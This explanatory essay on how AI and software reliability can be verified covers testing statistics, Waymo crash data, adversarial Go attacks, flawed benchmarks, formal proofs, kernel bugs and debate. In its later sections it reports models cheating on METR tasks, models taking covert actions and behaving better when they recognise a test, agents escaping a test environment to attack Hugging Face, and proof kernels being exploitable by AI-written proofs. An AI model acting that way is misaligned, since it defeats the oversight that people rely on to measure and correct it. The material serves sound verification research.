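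If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, the checker can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% means her method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20. How likely this particular agent is to be that reliable also depends on what she knew about it beforehand.

The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. If the designer repairs the fault, she has a new system, and the old trials count as evidence about it only if the repair didn't break anything else.

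### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates this low, and they also rejected two apparent shortcuts.

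One shortcut is to extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as programmers repair faults. If a program runs for 10 hours before its first failure, then 100 before the next, then 1,000, then 10,000, the trend suggests that it will run for a billion hours after five more repairs. But finding the remaining faults would take more than 100 million hours, and a single bad repair could end the trend.

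The other shortcut combines separately written versions. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures were independent, the system would fail once in ten billion hours, which is better than the target. The system meets the target only if no more than one in 10,000 of a version's failures coincides with a failure of the other. To establish this, by the rule of three, a tester would have to see 30,000 failures without a coincidence. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes three billion hours, the same as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs had already shown that a designer can't simply assume independence.

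Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the earlier paper arose from a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. They argued that it is often harder to show that a product meets such a requirement than to build one that does.

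A tester seldom starts from nothing, though. She may know how similar products performed or how carefully the programmers worked. One way to express such prior evidence is as a number of failure-free hours that the system has, in effect, already run. If the prior evidence is worth *a* hours and the test adds *t*, then under a standard assumption about the possible failure rates, the chance of a further *s* hours without failure is

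(*a* + *t*) / (*a* + *t* + *s*).

With no prior evidence, a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 10,000. To conclude from the same test that it has a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, a tester would need prior evidence equivalent to 999,990,000 hours of running without failure, so she would have to be almost as confident before the test as after it.

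Prior evidence is more useful when it narrows the range of possible failure rates. Suppose that after a design review, a tester believes a program has a 90% chance of having no serious fault and a 10% chance of having one that causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours. A faulty program would survive 50,000 hours of testing only 0.7% of the time, so a test of that length without a failure raises her confidence from 90% to 99.9%. If the possible fault causes a failure only once in a million hours, the same test barely raises her confidence. The review therefore has to rule out faults that rarely cause failures before testing can make her confident that the program has no serious fault.

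Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 nonetheless recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

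### Driverless cars

Testing works much better for car crashes, which are common, usually visible, and recorded for human drivers too. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million.

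Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly four million miles without an injury would have been enough. Kalra and Paddock treated such figures as a theoretical minimum, because real cars will have some crashes that injure people. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence of safety, whether measured by injuries or by deaths.

Google's project became the company Waymo, which has since accumulated miles by carrying passengers. Its public record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five US urban areas. The comparison group is everyone driving passenger vehicles on the same types of road in those areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

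| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The calculation treats the rates for human drivers as exact, so the intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not mistakes in the comparison.

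Time of day is one possible source of such mistakes, because crashes are more frequent late at night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo adjusted for it over an earlier 127 million miles. They found 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%). Waymo's cars drove a larger share of their miles at dangerous times and in dangerous places than human drivers did. Human drivers who drove at the same times and places would have crashed 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average.

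The human crash rate is also uncertain because some crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. If all injury crashes were reported, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% under Waymo's assumption.

The choice of unit can strongly affect how an automated fleet compares with human drivers. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair human figure is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile driven. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. Using crashes per mile for human drivers would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to them as it should.

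Waymo employees carried out these analyses, and the company has an interest in the result. Anyone can check the crashes, which companies must report to the federal regulator, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

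IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. That method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

Being safer than the average driver is a lower standard than being safer than a careful one. Human crash rates include crashes by people who are drunk, distracted or half asleep, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Waymo has compared its cars with an alert, sober driver in simulations, but not using real crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

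Deaths are still too rare to measure separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths. A fleet three times as safe would average one, and could easily have none or three by chance. Their figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths. One death in a crash involving the fleet, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

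Smaller divisions of the data have the same problem. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The record also combines many versions of the software and includes little or no driving in snow. A new version or a different climate could make the cars more dangerous without changing these averages noticeably for some time.

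### Weaknesses that an opponent can find

Tests drawn from ordinary use include each situation about as often as it normally arises. If a game-playing system always fails in a situation that arises once in a million games, 10,000 test games have only a 1% chance of including it. The failure does little harm while the situation stays rare, but an opponent who knows about it can create that situation every time.

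In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such situations in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The second program did not play Go well, but it lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat in time. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

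KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, had learned mainly by playing against itself. Neither side knew how to attack a ring, so millions of games did not expose the weakness. Ordinary test games against people or other programs would probably have missed it too. The attack also won some games against Go programs the attacker had never trained against, so comparing several programs would not have reliably found it.

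In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on positions people had constructed to show the weakness, trained a program repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced the usual type of neural network with another. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the ring attack. A designer who tested the repaired program only against the old attack would have concluded that she had fixed the problem.

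These attackers could play as many games against the program as they needed and learn from every result. An outsider who has only a few attempts at a system, or can't see whether they succeeded, would find weaknesses more slowly. But Go is an unusually favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed and the program was already far better than people on average. The rule of three doesn't apply to such attacks, because it covers only trials chosen in the same way as the cases the system will later meet.

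### When the answer key is wrong

People write most tests of AI systems, and they make mistakes. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a flawless system scores 95%, and a worse system can beat it. On a test of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong answers in the key, a system that makes 20 mistakes, 15 of which match mistakes in the key, scores 960, while a flawless system scores 950. The mistakes could match because the system learned from the same books as the people who wrote the key, or because it saw the key during training.

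Faults in a test matter little when systems are much worse at answering the questions than the people who wrote them, because a system that gets 40% of the questions wrong makes far more errors than the answer key contains. As systems improve, the test's faults account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks, no longer measured coding ability well. Each task describes a fault in a real program, and automatic tests check whether the model has repaired it. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so some passes may have come from memory.

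FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had similar trouble although specialists had written it. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Small differences between high scores on the original were therefore weak evidence of which model was better. A flawless system could still have scored above 58% on the original, because an error in a problem doesn't always cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

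Both audits show that people can repair a test after systems have overtaken it. But checking where strong systems fail or disagree with the key, as OpenAI did, mainly finds the faults that lower scores. A test that accepts a wrong program, or a key that repeats a common misconception, raises scores and goes unnoticed. Correcting only the faults that lower scores makes every system look better, including those that benefit from the remaining faults. Training on the faulty test makes the problem worse, because the system can learn to exploit the test's faults.

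### Tasks that are too long to measure

An accurate answer key doesn't help if the test has too few hard tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate a horizon of several days, it needs tasks of about that length, evidence of how long people take to do them, and a dependable way to score the results. Such tasks are expensive to make. In May 2026 METR said estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

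A few long tasks can't establish much about a model's reliability. If a model completes all five of the longest tasks in a test, its failure rate on tasks like them could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it completes every task in the test, the result can show only that its horizon is longer than the tasks, not how much longer.

METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

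Cheating should count as failure when the question is whether the model will do a job as instructed, which favours a low estimate. That estimate may be too low for judging what the model could do if it tried, since a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. The attempts can't settle this, because the model didn't complete the task without the shortcut.

### Systems that recognise a test

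All of these measurements assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it was running, so repeating the test would have given the same wrong figure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but an AI system may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

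In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers therefore varied how aware the models were of being tested, and found that covert actions became less common when awareness rose and more common when it fell. They couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

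Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but takes covert actions in 10% of the rest. The measured rate of covert action will be 1%. If the system treats real work like an unrecognised test, the true rate will be 10%, and more tests of the same kind will only make the checker more confident of the 1%.

Anthropic reported a related result later that month for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, instead of relying on what the model wrote. Some kinds of bad behaviour then became moderately more common. This method can reveal recognition that doesn't appear in the model's writing, but the suppression may also disturb other processing, so the new rate of bad behaviour isn't necessarily the rate in real use.

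A tester can also build tests from records of real work, which makes them harder for the system to recognise as tests, or measure the system in use, as Waymo does. Measuring in use removes the difference between the test and the work, but any failures it finds can harm people. Someone also has to notice each failure, which is easy when a car crash injures someone but hard when a system acts covertly.

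## Checking answers by certificate and proof

A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test can defeat any method that predicts its later behaviour from a sample. It is much less able to mislead a checker who confirms every answer it gives in use. The checker doesn't need to repeat the work if the answer, like the factors of 8,051, is much easier to confirm than to find.

### Confirming a product without multiplying

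Suppose a system multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the product as *C*. The usual method takes 10,000 multiplications for each of the 100 million entries, or 10¹² in total. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test. The checker tosses a coin 10,000 times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, multiplies *C* by *r*, and compares the two resulting columns. If *C* is right, the columns match. This takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, because she never multiplies one matrix by another.

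For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer *C* has 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), multiplying it by *B* and then *A* gives (41, 93), while multiplying it by *C* gives (41, 94), so the checker finds the error. If *r* is (1, 0), the zero removes the second column of *C*, which contains the error, and both calculations give (19, 43). The checker misses the error whenever the coin for that column comes up zero, which happens half the time.

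Any wrong product passes a round with probability at most one half. If every coin is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, that last coin can land two ways, giving two different values for the gap between the routes in that entry's row. At most one of these values is zero, and the product passes only if the gap is zero. The chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh coins is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take about six billion multiplications, less than 1% of the work of recomputing the product.

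An ordinary test's false acceptance rate can depend on which system produces the answers. Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong product, whether a faulty chip or an opponent produced it, because the checker picks the random vector *r* herself. She has to keep *r* secret until the system has answered, because a system given *r* in advance could put its errors where they would cancel.

### Answers that come with evidence

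Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea in 1989, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their *program checker* examines one answer at a time. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost always approves the answer. If that particular answer is wrong, the checker almost always reports a bug, whatever the program does on other inputs. The checker may also run the program on other inputs, a form of questioning similar to that in the interactive proofs then being developed. Blum and Kannan required the checker itself to do much less work than the program, which prevents a designer from reusing the program's method in the checker and repeating its mistakes.

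A system can supply a *certificate* with its answer, extra output that lets a checker confirm the answer with much less work than it took to find. Suppose a scheduling program reports that it can fill only 97 of tomorrow's 100 shifts, with each person working at most one. Its roster shows that 97 is possible. To show that 98 isn't, the program could list ten shifts that only seven people are qualified to work, so at least three must stay empty. The checker needs to look at only those ten shifts, not at other possible rosters. For problems of this form, a suitable list always exists.

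Many answers have no known short certificate. A chess program can show a winning line, but a proof that a move is the best might have to cover an enormous number of replies. A certificate also confirms only the claim it accompanies. If the list of qualifications is out of date, both the roster and the ten-shift list may be wrong about who can work.

### Proof by an author nobody trusts

A *formal proof* is a certificate that can cover infinitely many cases. Each step applies one of a fixed list of rules, such as deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A small program called a *kernel* checks each step, but not the author's reasons for choosing it. The author can be a student, a search program or a language model that is wrong 99 times out of 100, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step.

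The specification is the statement that the proof establishes, and the kernel can't check whether that specification is what the designer wanted. A designer might specify only that a sorting program's output must be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification. The designer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, provide good evidence that proof removes errors that ordinary engineering misses. For their 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one in several ways and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others.

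One of the compilers tested, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no mistranslations in its proved middle stages, although they had found some in the middle stages of every other compiler. CompCert's errors came from parts without a proof and from a formal description of the processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number. Proof may not explain the whole difference, because CompCert also attempts fewer optimisations than the leading compilers and so has fewer chances to go wrong.

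In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (several computers sharing data) that had been proved correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, where similar systems without proofs often have bugs. Most were in the code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk, where the proofs' assumptions were false. The researchers then built a tool to test these connections, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The proofs therefore made testing more productive by narrowing down where errors could still occur.

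In April 2026 the blog kirancodes.me described a similar exercise, in which an AI agent ran more than 105 million automatically generated tests on a compression library that its developers had proved correct. According to a comment on Hacker News (2026), one fault was a memory error in the supporting software on which the proved program ran. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem doesn't cover files that are damaged or made by an attacker, so the library could crash on such a file without contradicting the theorem.

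### Mathematics written by AI

The compression library's proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that AI companies also use to check their models' mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and formed 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

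OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI revised another fourteen. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the collection to be right or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the majority that have no Lean version.

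A Lean version doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the kernel accepted it.

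Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced the proof, with the Lean version, in September 2026. In one lemma (an intermediate result), the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

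This matters to readers who want to use the paper's lemma in other work, because they need the lemma itself to be right. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof and compare the final Lean statement, with its definitions, to the original problem.

Errors in the final statement are more serious, because the kernel then certifies the wrong theorem. They are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied exactly from a paper can change its meaning. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review before a person found them by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

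It isn't clear how much of this review OpenAI's manuscripts received. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) notes that the catalogue of formal versions listed its review status as unchecked. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that for ten earlier results, in August, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that then formalised the arguments. If the model misunderstood a problem, it could make the same mistake in the paper and in the Lean statement, so the two would still agree.

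A second model can catch some of these errors by writing its own specification and trying to prove it equivalent to the original. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited 161 programming tasks with formal specifications and classed 81 as flawed. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the flawed tasks and wrongly flagged eight of the other 80. But in three of the runs that missed a flaw, the model's own specification contained the same error as the original. In two others, the proof was worthless because no program could meet either specification. The audit's list of flaws was based on the work of another model, Claude, so it could also miss a mistake that all the models shared.

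In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu propose automatic checks, such as searching for counterexamples to the formal statement and inspecting the assumptions behind the proof. These checks can expose an impossible or trivial statement, but they can't show that a sensible statement is the one the designer meant.

### Who checks the checker

The kernel is a program too, and reading a program's source code might not be enough to trust it. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, showed why in 1984. His *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that always worked. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both tricks to the copy. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and each new version would still contain them, even though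 anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong.

One defence is to use a second compiler that doesn't share the trick. David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler doesn't contain the trick, the final output should match it exactly, and any difference has to be investigated. The method works unless both compilers contain a matching trick.

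Proof checkers use similar protections. A small kernel gives people less code to inspect, and independent programmers can write other kernels that check the same proofs. Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Some proof methods give up part of this protection for speed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. The proof's correctness then depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements.

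A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) described such bugs as rare but not unknown. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five, most of them found with the help of AI.

One of the bugs let Ramana Kumar, working with AI, produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it because it did not check part of a definition. A week-old version of nanoda did check that part, but accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug of its own. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design.

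An OpenAI researcher used the company's internal models to find three more faults, which show both the value and the limits of a second kernel. According to Lean's September release notes, nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one fault but accepted a false proof based on another. The third depended on overflowing a counter in Lean's supporting software, and it didn't affect kernels that run without that software, such as nanoda.

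All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs by honest mathematicians. They matter more when an AI system writes the proofs, especially if training rewards every proof the kernel accepts. The probability that two kernels independently make the same mistake is then a poor guide to the risk, because a single proof can exploit a different weakness in each, as in the Collatz example. As with other tests, it helps to keep one kernel out of training.

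### What no method can decide

Even a perfect kernel would not let anyone sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. *Rice's theorem*, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof connects such questions to Turing's 1936 result that no method can always tell whether a program eventually stops. Suppose a method could always tell whether a program will ever output the command "delete". For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs the command only if *P* stops, so the method could tell whether *P* stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

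Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a designer from proving things about a particular program. A program that prints the number 4 and stops will never output "delete", and she can prove that in a line or two. She can also write a more complicated program together with its proof, as CompCert's developers did, and reject any program that comes without one. The Linux operating system similarly refuses to run certain small programs inside its core unless an automatic check can establish that they are safe. The check rejects some safe programs as a result, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a method that errs in this direction.

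Kang and Kim use the same mathematics to explain why finding an attack is easier to certify than ruling one out. A working attack is a certificate that a system is unsafe, but even a million failed attacks don't certify that it is safe, because the next one might work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They combined several previously unknown weaknesses in the environment, which OpenAI had tested beforehand. Kang and Kim prove that even a very skilled attacker with a limited number of attempts will wrongly report "no attack exists" for infinitely many programs. Their result concerns all possible programs, so it doesn't show how often such a report would be wrong about the software people use.

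Translation into Lean has a similar limit. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can faithfully resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, and they show that this problem is harder than deciding whether programs stop. Here too the limit applies to a method for all texts, and mathematicians can still carefully check a particular statement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending proof from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. This would require a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can put an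 upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For an AI system that controls a power grid, for example, the world model would describe the lines, generators and possible faults. The specification might require that no line ever carry more than its rated load. An AI system could propose the controls and also write the proof, because the verifier's check would not depend on who wrote it.

Later that year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a symbolic model and not directly to the world. He argued that the most worrying threats from AI involve people, living cells and other systems that are too complex to model in enough detail, and whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support part of this objection, because the proofs relied on false assumptions even about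 networks and disks, which are much simpler than people.

Suppose a proof shows that, if the world model is right, the chance of a disaster is below one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the proof by itself can guarantee only that the overall chance is below about 1%. Proving a bound of one in a billion would hardly change that figure. To reduce it, the designer needs better evidence for the model. Most of that evidence has to come from observation and testing, so the limits on testing apply again when the disaster is too rare to measure.

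Advocates of the proposal can answer that some models are good enough, and that designers could restrict powerful systems to tasks that have such models. For example, engineers know much more about power lines than about how a conversation will affect someone's beliefs. Even a proof about a simplified model of a power grid would rule out many bad controls.

The labor of writing proofs was another serious obstacle in 2024. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, had taken roughly 20 person-years. AI may remove much of that labor, but progress has been uneven. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compared models released up to April 2026 on 20 programming tasks. Their success rates were 75 to 95 percentage points higher at writing code that passed the tests than at proving a given program correct. Six months later, OpenAI published Lean proofs for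 well over a hundred manuscripts' worth of research mathematics. The tasks differ, so these results don't measure how fast models improved at proving programs correct. Making proofs easier to write would not correct a wrong specification or world model.

### Why "does no harm" is not a specification

An insulin pump shows why a broad promise of safety is difficult to prove. "The pump never delivers more than two units in an hour" is a specification, because a programmer can express it in terms of the pump's commands. Meeting that specification doesn't guarantee that the pump does no harm, because two units may be too much for a patient who has skipped lunch and too little for one whose blood sugar is already high.

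Suppose the designer defines harm directly, by requiring that no patient be worse off with the pump than without it. To prove that the pump meets this requirement, she would need a model of what would have happened to every patient without the pump. The requirement is also too weak, because a pump that never delivers insulin meets it. If she instead requires that no patient be worse off than with the best possible treatment, every slightly imperfect dose counts as harm, so no real pump can comply.

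A general-purpose AI system makes the problem harder, because it can affect people through advice, software, purchases and other people's decisions. Whether some of these effects are harmful depends on what people owe each other, and people may still disagree about that after reflection. The designer can still prove narrower limits, such as that the system can't spend more than $100 or send a message without approval. Each limit rules out one route to harm, if the proof's assumptions hold. But the system can stay within every proven limit and still cause a harm that neither the designer nor the checker thought of.

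## Debate and other ways to question a stronger system

Many claims come without a proof or a short certificate, but a checker can still question the system that makes them. Police interview suspects on the same principle, because a true story stays consistent whatever they ask, while a liar has to invent details that may conflict. An *interactive proof* makes this idea precise. A weak verifier questions a powerful *prover* she doesn't trust, choosing her questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. The prover can convince her of a true claim but will almost always fail to convince her of a false one, whatever it answers.

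### A false total that spreads

Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a formula over every combination of 30 inputs, each 0 or 1. There are about a billion combinations, too many for the verifier to add up herself. A formula with two inputs is enough to show how she can check the total.

Let *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9, but the prover claims the total is 10. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* as a formula in *x*. The correct formula is 5*x* + 2, which gives 2 at *x* = 0 and 7 at *x* = 1, for a total of 9. To support its claim of 10, the prover has to give a different formula, such as 6*x* + 2.

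The verifier now picks a random value for *x*, say 7. The prover's expression gives 44, but the correct value is 37, so the prover has to defend a second false claim, that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) is 44. The verifier asks for *f*(7, *y*) with *y* left open. The correct answer, 23*y* + 7, would again reveal the lie, so the prover answers 30*y* + 7. She picks *y* = 4, which makes the prover's answer 127, but when she calculates *f*(7, 4) herself, she gets 99.

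Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks each value at random from a million numbers, the prover has at most a one in a million chance of escaping detection in each round. With 30 inputs, none of them squared, she needs 30 short rounds and one calculation, and the total chance that she misses a false claim is at most 30 in a million.

A more elaborate version of this method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the method needs *f* to have a value at *x* = 7, even though the original question concerned only 0 and 1. Human judgement has no such values. If *x* records whether a contract has a penalty clause, a lawyer can judge the contract with the clause (*x* = 1) or without it (*x* = 0), but *x* = 7 doesn't describe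 any contract.

An *oracle* is a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, and computer scientists often use one to represent human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that the PSPACE result for a single prover doesn't hold for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, and that adding a second prover restores it.

### Two systems and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question while a person or a weaker system judges which is right. Each step narrows the dispute until the judge has only one small point to decide.

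Suppose a ledger has the entries 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 1, 8 and 6, which add up to 42. One system claims that the total is 43, and another disputes it. The first system must then give a total for each half of the ledger, and it answers 22 and 21. Its opponent accepts the 22 and disputes the 21. The first system divides the 21 into 6 and 15, and the opponent disputes the 15. The first system divides the 15 into 8 and 7, and the opponent disputes the 7. That 7 is the first system's claim about the last entry, so the judge has to read only one of the eight entries to see that it is actually 6.

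A ledger with 1,048,576 entries would take 20 divisions, and the judge would still read only one entry, because the opponent chooses the half containing the error each time. A judge who chose halves at random would reach the incorrect entry about one time in a million.

### Optimal play and a correct judge

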